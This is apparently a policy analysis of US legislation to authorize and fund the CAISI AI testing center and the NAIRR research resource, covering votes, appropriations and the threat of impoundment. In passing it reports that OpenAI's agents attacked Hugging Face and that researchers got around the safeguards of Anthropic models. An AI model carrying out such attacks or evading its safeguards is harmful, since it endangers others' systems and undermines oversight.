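Obernolte's explanation is not very convincing, because too high a figure would have cost taxpayers nothing unless appropriators chose to provide the money. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, gave a better clue to the reason in his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee. He "fully" supported a larger authorization and thought the center might need even more than the amendments proposed. But he wanted to avoid any change that could hurt the bill's chances later, and promised to work with the sponsors to find the right amount.

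Babin did not say what might hurt the bill, but it was most likely the House Republican rule that normally keeps bills costing more than $100 million off the fast suspension procedure. The center would be right at that limit at $20 million a year for five years. At $100 million a year, it would cost about $500 million, and the sponsors would need either a waiver from party leaders or a large cut to another program.

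Babin's promise included no deadline or sum. He also put off the decision until a floor vote was near, so there was little pressure to settle the amount unless leaders scheduled one.

The unanimous votes may overstate how much the members agreed. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about nearby communities. She did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea. Members also reached agreement on CAISI's duties partly by leaving its budget and staffing for later.

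### Where the bills went next

| Bill | Last known step | Status afterward |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (CAISI) | House committee vote, June 25 | Still listed as in committee in late August |
| H.R. 2385 (NAIRR) | House committee vote, June 25 | No further action listed by early September |
| S. 3952 (CAISI and other programs) | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, February 26 | No committee vote known |
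| S. 4441 (NAIRR) | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, April 29 | No committee vote known |

The status of H.R. 9363 comes from the bill tracker PRIA, and the status of H.R. 2385 comes from LegiScan. Neither tracker showed that the committee had formally reported its bill to the full House, a step the committee also seems to have skipped in 2024. House leaders could still have brought up the bills, because a motion to suspend the rules also waives the reporting requirement.

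None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A day later, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House had left until after the November midterms. That left a few weeks in November and December for any vote.

In the Senate, both bills went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Cruz opposed the 2024 AISI bill, so it would not be surprising if these bills stalled there. But his earlier opposition doesn't prove that he is blocking them, especially since the sponsors rewrote the CAISI bill to fit Trump's policy.

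### The defense bill and a year-end package

The annual defense bill, the NDAA, was again the most obvious larger bill to attach AI measures to, and members tried to add other AI proposals to it. In June, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, filed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have had the Defense Department build and test highly secure data centers that could resist attacks by foreign governments. The department would have had to consult the head of CAISI, which would have given the center a small role in defense policy without writing it into law.

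Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, wanted an exemption from antitrust law for companies that work together on AI security risks. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have protected them when they shared information or coordinated certain ways of reducing those risks. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators working on a similar idea had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year.

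Filing an amendment in the House does not guarantee a vote on it. The House Rules Committee set a "structured rule" for the defense bill, which let members offer only the amendments the committee selected. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

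On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began preparing a package that included the NDAA and a stopgap spending bill. Such a package could include H.R. 9363 or H.R. 2385 if leaders of both parties agreed, and neither bill would then need separate floor time. But negotiators would probably want approval from the committees that oversee the two bodies, including Cruz's. The NAIRR bill had also already failed to get into the defense bill in 2024.

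### The dispute over state laws

H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385 do not override any state AI law, but the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft Obernolte released in early June, would. It would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also contains provisions for both CAISI and NAIRR, and it had three sponsors from each party.

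Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society organizations, AI safety advocates and labor groups criticized this part of the draft. One group called it "a generational mistake" to keep states from dealing with new harms. Congress had passed no comparable rules, so states had been writing their own. Democrats in Congress also objected.

The sponsors could reply that their draft would fill the gap, because it pairs the limit on states with federal audits and reporting duties for the largest developers. The limit is also temporary, and its wording seems to leave states free to regulate how people and companies use AI. Developers would get one set of rules for building models. But the limit on states would apply as soon as the law took effect, while the first audits could be a year away.

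Some Republicans also criticized the draft, saying its regulations could hold back innovation. The conservative Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* pointed out that the draft did not mention protecting children, unlike Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival proposal, which had strict safeguards for them. Obernolte wanted Congress to deal with child safety in another bill, his spokesperson said. He favored passing several bills to carry out the White House's March AI framework.

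Blackburn has a rival framework, but she also supports a law for CAISI, as an original sponsor of S. 3952. The Republican complaint about regulation does not fit H.R. 9363 well. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* stresses that the center could not make or enforce rules.

Obernolte reduced the problem by introducing the CAISI bill separately. In July he and Lori Trahan, the draft's lead Democrat, also introduced the draft's rules for developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. A separate bill also has to pass through fewer committees. H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385 went only to the Science Committee, while H.R. 8516, which LegiScan lists as related to the CREATE AI Act, went to seven.

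The two separate bills did not move quickly after June 25, as they should have if the dispute over state laws had been the only obstacle. Neither did the nine other AI bills that Saxena counted. However, leaders who want a national AI law have a reason to save popular measures for a larger package, because one with money for universities and a testing center is harder to vote against. No public statement from House leaders confirms that they did this. That strategy would explain why they left bills with no recorded opposition off the floor, but so would lack of interest.

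### Did safety groups want more?

When the June draft came out, Roll Call reported that some safety advocates considered it too weak. Those advocates could still support a law for CAISI or NAIRR. Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed the CREATE AI Act and welcomed the committee's vote (MacKenzie, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). Trahan's office said a broad coalition of independent safety organizations backed the FRONTIER Act, which would add mandatory duties for developers.

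The two requests complement each other, since rules for developers would work better if the government had people who understood advanced models. But passing a small, popular bill could give Congress an excuse to stop there, so a group that wants mandatory audits may prefer to keep the bill in a larger package. The groups' support for the separate bills suggests that most of them did not consider this a serious risk.

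Industry was not an obstacle to the NAIRR bill. The bill's endorsers included ITI, a technology trade association, and IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

### Floor time

House leaders had 12 weeks between the committee vote and the members' departure, though the August recess took up much of that time. On September 14, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the next recess until the House had passed AI safeguards.

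Two days later, ten members of both parties wrote to House leaders to ask for immediate action. They argued that committees had already approved "dozens" of bipartisan bills that could strengthen AI oversight, security and transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Don Beyer, who had introduced the CREATE AI Act with Obernolte, helped lead the effort. Foushee and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, signed the letter; both were original cosponsors of H.R. 9363. Obernolte also signed, though majority-party sponsors don't usually have to press their own leaders in public over a bill that nobody on their committee voted against.

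A crowded schedule only partly explains the delay. On September 15, St. George (2026) wrote in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, but that the House was about to take up a bill to protect residents from the cost of powering data centers. The House passed that bill the next day, the Associated Press reported. Utility bills were a major issue in the midterm campaign, and voters could see a benefit from that bill more easily than from a testing center at NIST.

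The House had also taken up a smaller NIST bill earlier in the year. On February 23, Babin himself moved to pass, under the suspension procedure, a bill that would direct the agency to develop AI resources for small businesses, according to CongressDocket. The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to Cruz's committee.

Judging by their committee votes, H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385 would probably have had the two-thirds majority they needed for the same procedure. Leaders therefore seem to have chosen not to bring them up before the election, whether to save them for a larger deal or because other bills mattered more to them. Time became a much bigger problem once the House had left, because members returned to a spending deadline, an unfinished defense bill and less than two months left in the Congress.

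### New reasons for a statute

In 2024, supporters mainly wanted a law so that a new president could not close AISI. By late 2026, Trump had kept it, and the federal government had become more directly involved in deciding when companies could release their strongest models.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The framework gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

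CAISI was well placed to run those tests, given AISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and CAISI's leading role in evaluations under the Action Plan. But it is unclear how much of the work CAISI does under the June order. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without a statute, the White House can give the work to CAISI or another agency and change the arrangement later without telling Congress.

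The framework was also less voluntary than the order suggested. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic had to withdraw the models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

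H.R. 9363 would leave the department's export powers in place, but as introduced, it would bar governments from regulating a company's activity using information the company had given the center for its work. If CAISI learned in a voluntary test that people could easily get around a model's safeguards, the company could argue that the department may not use that finding to demand an export license. The department would then need other evidence, such as the work of outside researchers. The restriction would protect companies that cooperate, but it could prevent the government from acting on its own best information about a dangerous model.

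In July, public attention turned to attacks by AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In their September letter, the ten members called such incidents "warning shots". Within days of the FRONTIER Act, other House members had proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

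H.R. 9363 would do little to stop such an attack in progress. Its new provisions on agents and automated research could help the government understand the risk, but the center would have no power to demand access to a system or switch one off. The bill's sponsors wrote it mostly to protect AI systems from hackers and foreign governments.

On September 29, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, and six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

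This resembles the audit system in Obernolte's discussion draft, but it imposes no legal duties and CAISI does not license the auditors. H.R. 9363 would not fill this gap because it gives CAISI no role in supervising auditors. Supporters of a narrow statute could still argue that Congress should first establish a competent testing office and add such powers once the office has experience.

### The next Congress

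Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then. The 29–0 votes would still show support for the ideas, but they would not count toward passing the reintroduced bills.

The change in control matters most for the committees. Babin, who promised to settle CAISI's authorization, will lose his committee chair. Lofgren, who backed both House bills in 2024, would normally replace him if she remains the senior Democrat. Cruz will lose his power to set the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda, and Maria Cantwell, who introduced the first bill to codify AISI, is the obvious candidate to replace him. Todd Young, the lead sponsor of both Senate bills, is serving a term that ends in January 2029. If the sponsors follow the pattern of the last two Congresses, a Democrat will lead the next versions and Young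 will remain the main Republican partner.

Cruz will still be able to object when leaders try to pass a bill by unanimous consent, and his opposition helped stop the AISI bill in 2024, when he was in the minority on his committee. Democrats will also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A modest CAISI bill should be easier to get signed than one with mandatory testing, because the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, has supported codifying the center.

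Expectations for AI legislation rose after the election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the differences among state laws.

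More interest in AI could help or hurt the two research bills. Democrats might pass them early, since both parties already support them. Or they might put them into a larger bill with mandatory rules for developers, in which case CAISI and NAIRR would again depend on whether a more contested bill passes.

The election also changed which party could gain by waiting. In late 2024 Republicans could expect a better deal in January, and now Democrats can. They could seek more money for CAISI or bring back the $430 million a year for NAIRR that the House committee approved in 2024. Republicans have a reason to pass H.R. 9363 before they lose control, because it would put a voluntary, nonregulatory version of CAISI into law. But they would probably need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have to decide whether to accept a law with $20 million a year and a five-year limit now or wait.

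## What authorization secures when the money is left to later

As written, H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a statute now and leave much of the argument about money for later. The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) names no sum for NAIRR, so it would leave that whole argument for later. Supporters argue that a law would make the two bodies last, though both have lasted about three years without one, and some federal bodies with a statute have recently lost grants, staff or their entire leadership.

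### What CAISI has received

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The request for fiscal 2027 appears in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. The dash in the table means that paper gives no request for that year.

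| Fiscal year | President's request | Authorized | Provided | Staff and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, because AISI did not exist when the request went to Congress | Nothing for AISI; about $85 million for all of NIST's AI work | $10 million | Consortium of more than 200 organizations |
| 2025 | — | Nothing for AISI; $93.7 million for all of NIST's AI work | $10 million | Agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by early 2025 |
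| 2026 | A $325 million cut to NIST as a whole | Nothing for CAISI; the 2020 act's figures for AI ended with 2025 | Up to $10 million | Lead role in model evaluations under the AI Action Plan |
| 2027 | $27 million | Nothing yet; H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million | Stopgap near the 2026 level until December 11 | 34 more posts for AI work, if Congress funds the request |

The body kept receiving money under presidents of both parties, although no statute had created it. But its funding did not grow, and in 2026 it was not guaranteed. In the statement explaining that year's spending law, quoted by the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ, appropriators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI. Read literally, the instruction allowed NIST to spend the full $55 million on AI work outside CAISI.

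The money also came late. Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, followed by stopgap funding, according to *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, a group that represents social scientists. Trump signed the full-year law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

NIST's regular research, including its work on AI, gained little from that law, even though the agency's total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, an increase that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed. One-time projects that members of Congress had requested accounted for $663 million, nearly as much as the whole $690 million increase.

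#### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration is now requesting an increase in CAISI's funding from $10 million to $27 million. About $1 million of the increase is for routine adjustments, and $16 million is to expand the center. About $11 million of the expansion would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and the security threats they pose. The other $5 million would go to research, published evaluations of the most advanced models, and promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values".

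The request would also add 34 posts for AI work at NIST. If all of them were at CAISI, the increase would equal about $470,000 per post. Much of the increase would therefore presumably pay for computing and other testing costs.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, supported the center at the July 22 hearing. "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," he told Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363. Kratsios said companies can easily outbid the government for people who know how to test models, so he wanted CAISI to recruit experts for limited "tours of duty". Obernolte replied that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed that week, as a sign that the center's work was urgent.

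Congress may not grant the request. House Appropriations Committee Democrats report that the House bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programs, apart from projects for members' districts. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the $729 million the White House requested. House appropriators could therefore fund the CAISI increase only by cutting other research more deeply than the White House proposed.

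The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. The bill would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither summary gives an amount for CAISI. Until Congress settles the full-year bill, CAISI is not assured of money for the 34 posts.

### NAIRR's growth without a statute

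Congress funds NSF through six accounts, the largest of which is for research. NAIRR has no account of its own, so NSF has to fund it from these six. The table therefore shows NSF's whole budget.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NAIRR | NSF's budget | What NAIRR delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing | $9.06 billion | Pilot opened; first 35 projects in May |
| 2025 | Nothing | $9.06 billion | More than 340 projects by April |
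| 2026 | Nothing | $8.75 billion | More than 800 projects by the end of the year |
| 2027 | Nothing; H.R. 2385 names no sum | Request $3.96 billion; House $7.0 billion; Senate $8.83 billion; stopgap near the 2026 level until December 11 | Operations center and regional hubs announced |

NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center on September 1, 2026, well after the pilot's planned two years had ended. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. The center will operate the web portal, coordinate the organizations that provide computers and data, and train users. It will also move suitable parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure.

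The 2023 task force's plan assigned most of these tasks to an "operating entity," as did every version of the CREATE AI Act that required one. NSF has now created something close to that entity without the act.

A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs will give researchers, students and teachers access to computing through partnerships with state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs. The $100 million is less than 4% of what the task force wanted for NAIRR over six years, so partners will have to add to it for the hubs to serve many people.

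NSF, other agencies and donors therefore pay for NAIRR. No statute fixes how much any of them must contribute or for how long. NSF can shrink the operations center when its award ends, and a company can stop offering cloud credits. The machines also depend on separate funding decisions. For example, the administration requested $81.5 million in 2027 funding for a large NSF computing facility under construction in Texas.

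The administration has funded other AI research in a similar way. At the July hearing, Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. In July 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. The president launched the Genesis Mission, the program that now organizes much of this work, that November.

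So a body can grow for years without a law authorizing it if the White House wants it and Congress keeps funding its parent agency. This is a limited test of durability, because NAIRR has not yet faced a president who wanted to close it. The budget request for 2027 would cut NSF by 55%.

### Targets that Congress did not meet

Appropriations can fall far below an authorization, as with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027 as part of a plan to expand American research. The House figure in the table comes from COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate figure from Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

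| NSF in fiscal 2027 | Amount | Gap below the authorized $18.9 billion | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.96 billion | $14.9 billion | 79% |
| House proposal | $7.0 billion | $11.9 billion | 63% |
| 2026 level, which the stopgap roughly continues | $8.75 billion | $10.2 billion | 54% |
| Senate proposal | $8.83 billion | $10.1 billion | 53% |

Even the Senate's proposal would provide less than half of the authorized sum. NSF's budget also fell by $310 million between 2025 and 2026, while the act was in force. The authorized target may have helped NSF's defenders resist a larger cut, but appropriators in both parties had other reasons to resist one, including the universities in their states.

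NIST had a similar experience with an earlier plan to double some of its accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021), appropriations for those accounts rose 42.3% between fiscal 2006 and 2016, or 3.6% a year. Doubling them in ten years would have taken growth of about 7.2% a year. Appropriations fell short of both the authorized levels and presidents' requests.

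But Congress kept funding those accounts after their authorizations lapsed at the end of fiscal 2013. The 2020 act authorized money for NIST's AI work only through fiscal 2025, but in 2026 appropriators still set aside at least $55 million for it, about 59% of the last authorized figure. Congress also keeps funding work covered by hundreds of other lapsed authorizations.

These cases suggest that an authorized sum has little influence on how much money an agency gets. They are weaker evidence about whether the rest of a statute matters, because NSF and NIST kept their duties and legal powers when the money fell short or the funding authorization lapsed.

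Two NIST programs show how much a program's survival depends on politics. In fiscal 1995, the Advanced Technology Program and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership together made up more than half of NIST's budget. Critics in Congress objected to giving federal money to industry, and both later faced proposals to eliminate them. Congress ended the Advanced Technology Program in 2007 and replaced it with another program. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small manufacturers, has survived under a 1988 law.

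For fiscal 2027 the White House again requested no money for the manufacturing centers and proposed using leftover money for an "orderly shutdown", but House appropriators kept the program at $175 million. The centers serve companies across the country, which gives many members of Congress a local reason to defend them. NAIRR's users are also widely spread, but CAISI is a single office without local branches.

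### When an administration withholds the money

The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) had its own statute and a regular appropriation, which supporters of CAISI and NAIRR want for those programs. Congress gave IMLS $294.8 million for fiscal 2025, including $180 million for grants to state library agencies. On March 14, 2025, the day before that appropriation became law, President Trump ordered IMLS and six other agencies to shrink.

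His order told IMLS to eliminate its "non-statutory components and functions" as far as the law allowed, and to reduce the work that Congress had required to "the minimum presence and function required by law". IMLS then canceled about 1,200 competitive grants and kept about 100. States that sued said it had also put 85% of its staff on leave.

#### What the auditors and courts decided

GAO ruled on June 16, 2025, that IMLS had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. That law lets a president delay or propose canceling appropriated money only in limited circumstances and after sending Congress a special message, which Trump had not sent. GAO calculated in *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) that the cuts left about $21.5 million to spend on everything except the state grants, about 19% of the $114.8 million Congress had provided for that work.

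The finding did not restore the money. Courts did more to restore it, though they disagreed at first. In May 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ordered IMLS to bring back its staff and resume payments. In June a judge in Washington refused to issue a similar order for library groups and suggested that their case might belong in the Court of Federal Claims, Publishers Weekly reported.

The administration argued that no statute limited an agency's discretion over staffing, according to Rhode Island Current. An appeals court was not persuaded and refused in September to suspend the Rhode Island judge's order. On November 21, 2025, eight months after Trump's order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island ruled for the 21 states that had sued, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Gutting IMLS and Other Small Agencies*. IMLS restored its grants in December, and the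 administration appealed in January 2026.

The order also covered the Minority Business Development Agency, whose history most resembles CAISI's. It is a Commerce Department agency that began under a 1969 executive order, and Congress wrote it into law in 2021. The states included it in their suit, and House appropriators have proposed funding it in fiscal 2027.

#### What this would mean for CAISI and NAIRR

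The statute gave IMLS protection because the states could argue that the president was dismantling something Congress had created. An order with the same wording would have required Commerce to eliminate CAISI altogether, since its work is a "non-statutory" function. If H.R. 9363 had been law, Commerce would have had to keep at least the minimum the law required.

The details of a law affect how large that minimum is. Under IMLS's statute, the director "shall approve" a state plan that meets the legal requirements. IMLS canceled three state grants on April 1, 2025, and reinstated them by May 5, but it took much longer to reinstate most of the competitive grants. H.R. 9363 has many firm duties of this kind. The House version of the CREATE AI Act has fewer, because NSF would have to create NAIRR only if its director finds the pilot successful.

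A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff harmed by the cut. The states could show that they had lost grants. CAISI gives out no comparable grants, and a company whose voluntary test was canceled might not want to sue the government over it. NAIRR's users might have a better case because they could lose computing time in the middle of a project.

Delay would also be a problem for CAISI. A library grant can resume after nine months, although the library may have laid off staff by then. CAISI's testers could find better-paid jobs within weeks, and the models they were testing would be out of date by the time a court ruled.

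EveryLibrary's *Celebrating the Federal Court Ruling Protecting IMLS* warned that the November ruling did not guarantee the institute's future, because Congress had not settled its 2026 appropriation. Although a court can require an agency to spend money Congress has appropriated, it cannot appropriate money for the next year.

#### Other cases at research agencies

In August 2025, GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services had also illegally withheld money from the National Institutes of Health, which canceled more than 1,800 grants between February and June of that year.

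At the July 2026 hearing, lawmakers also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, and he said he was not aware of the details. Senate appropriators have since drafted new requirements for NSF to report its spending plans. They also complained that the administration had not followed earlier limits on cuts to parts of the agency. If NSF can hold back grants, money appropriated for NAIRR might not reach researchers on time either.

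The 1950 law that created NSF says that the foundation "shall consist of" a director and the National Science Board, its governing body. Trump dismissed all 22 board members, leaving the board empty after April 25, 2026, and every seat was still vacant in early July. Senate appropriators expressed alarm at the dismissals and proposed to keep the board's funding at $5 million. So even if Congress wrote CAISI into law and funded it, a future president who disliked it could leave its director's post empty and the office without direction.

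### Which provisions would work without new money

H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385 would each make some changes as soon as they became law, but other provisions would have little effect until Congress provided more money.

| Provision | Effect if Congress adds no money |
|---|---|
| Legal existence of CAISI | The Commerce Department could not abolish it on its own for five years |
| CAISI's duty to evaluate American and foreign AI systems | Binding, but the bill does not set a number or quality of tests |
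| CAISI's annual report to Congress | Full effect, at low cost |
| Up to 15 specially paid experts | NIST could make the appointments but would have to find the salaries |
| Protection of companies' confidential information | Full effect for five years |
| $20 million a year for CAISI | No direct effect; gives appropriators a figure |
| Legal existence of NAIRR | Depends on NSF's director finding the pilot successful |
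| In-kind contributions to NAIRR | Full effect, though the pilot already accepts donated computing |

The annual report could be useful even if it costs little. A thin report would show Congress that the center lacked staff or access to models. A few years of reports would also help Congress decide how much money the center needs, a question the House committee left open in June.

Hiring powers also have some value even without new money. Kratsios's main concern was recruitment, and normal federal salaries would limit CAISI's hiring even if it had a larger budget. But experts hired under these powers would quickly use up a small budget. If each tester hypothetically cost $400,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, 15 of them would take $6 million of CAISI's current $10 million.

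An authorized sum can also give supporters a figure to cite in budget talks. In July, the House Science Committee's staff pointed out that the NSF request was 79% below the amount authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act. H.R. 9363 would let them make the same comparison for CAISI, but they could not make it for NAIRR because H.R. 2385 contains no figure.

The law would not prevent a stopgap funding bill from delaying new work, and its protections would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed them. Congress already has this problem with a law on sharing information about cyberattacks. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that September's stopgap extended that law only to December 11. CAISI's confidentiality rule could depend on the same kind of last-minute extension.

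### Could an unfunded duty drain NIST or NSF?

At NIST, the danger depends on where the money would come from. NIST has $56 million for AI in 2026, about $46 million of it for work outside CAISI. If NIST doubled CAISI's budget to $20 million by taking money from that other work, it would have to cut the other work by about 22%. That could affect the AI risk framework and research on measuring bias.

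If NIST spread the cost across its whole research account, the loss would be much smaller. The full $20 million is about 2.4% of the $844 million the account received in 2026, excluding one-time projects. But Obernolte's $100 million would be more than NIST's entire AI budget, including the $73 million requested for 2027, so an unfunded CAISI of that size is not realistic.

The 2027 request shows how such choices might look. It would add $17 million for AI while cutting quantum science by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. The administration may have wanted those cuts anyway. Still, NIST staff who work on quantum measurement have reason to worry about a new, unfunded AI duty.

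H.R. 9363 would not require NIST to spend $20 million. NIST could meet its duties under the bill with a small staff, a few tests a year and a short annual report. The more likely harm is therefore to CAISI itself, which would have to use its present budget to cover seven kinds of security threat as well as foreign models, AI agents and automated research.

NAIRR could cost its parent agency, NSF, much more. The $430 million a year that the House committee authorized in 2024 would equal about 5% of NSF's research and education money in 2026, and almost 13% under the president's request for 2027. NSF estimates that under the same request it would fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. Funding NAIRR at full scale would then leave less grant money for the researchers who are supposed to use it.

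This is the loss that CRA warned about in 2025. The House committee's 2026 version reduces the risk by leaving the decision to NSF's director, but the weaker duty also gives NAIRR less protection. A hostile director would find it hard to escape a firm duty to run NAIRR, but carrying it out would be expensive for an agency short of money. Without attaching money, Congress has to accept either weaker protection for NAIRR or an expensive duty for NSF.

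Under either chamber's bill, NSF could also limit costs by continuing something like the present pilot. The act would then mostly protect what exists, and researchers would have to wait for separate appropriations for the much larger system the task force planned.

### Authorize now or wait for the money

Supporters of passing H.R. 9363 now can point to the IMLS case. CAISI would be easiest to close while it has no statute, and the bill would protect it as soon as the president signed it. Sponsors who wait for agreement on a larger budget could lose their chance, as sponsors did in 2024. The law would also cost appropriators nothing at first, so they would have little reason to block it.

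There is also unusual agreement that the center needs more money. Obernolte, Kratsios and Brian Babin, the House Science Committee's chairman, have all said so, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. But none of them controls appropriations, and the House appropriators proposed less for NIST's research than the White House requested.

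The $20 million figure is the best reason to hesitate. It is $7 million below the administration's request for 2027, and House and Senate rules treat an authorized sum as a ceiling. A bill meant to strengthen CAISI could give appropriators a reason to offer less than the president wants. The ceiling might not limit funding in practice, because the rules apply to the text of spending bills, and in 2026 CAISI's share appeared only in the accompanying statement. But a member looking for savings could still cite the $20 million figure.

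The five-year sunset makes a slow start more damaging, because the five years would begin at enactment, whether or not money had arrived. If appropriators took two years to raise CAISI's budget, the center would have only three years to show results before Congress had to renew the law. By then it might have mainly a record of underfunded work, which opponents could use against renewal.

Passing the bill could also reduce the pressure on Congress, since a later fight over the center's budget would get less attention than the law itself. Much the same happened with the CHIPS and Science Act. Its authorization was big news in 2022, but the annual funding shortfalls since then have drawn attention mostly from scientists and budget specialists.

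The case for authorizing CAISI before funding is settled is still stronger than the case for waiting, because most of what H.R. 9363 adds would cost little and the center already has some money. The case is weaker for NAIRR. NSF has already set up the operator that the act would require, the House version lets the director decline to create the resource, and neither that version nor its sponsors' promises of partnership would pay for much more computing.

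Sponsors could fix the problem with CAISI's ceiling by removing the dollar figure, since GAO treats a law that assigns duties as enough authority to fund them. But supporters would then have no target figure in budget talks. Sponsors could instead raise the authorization to at least $27 million a year, the amount the White House has requested. That would total $135 million over five years, above the House Republicans' limit for the suspension procedure, though Democrats could drop that limit in January.
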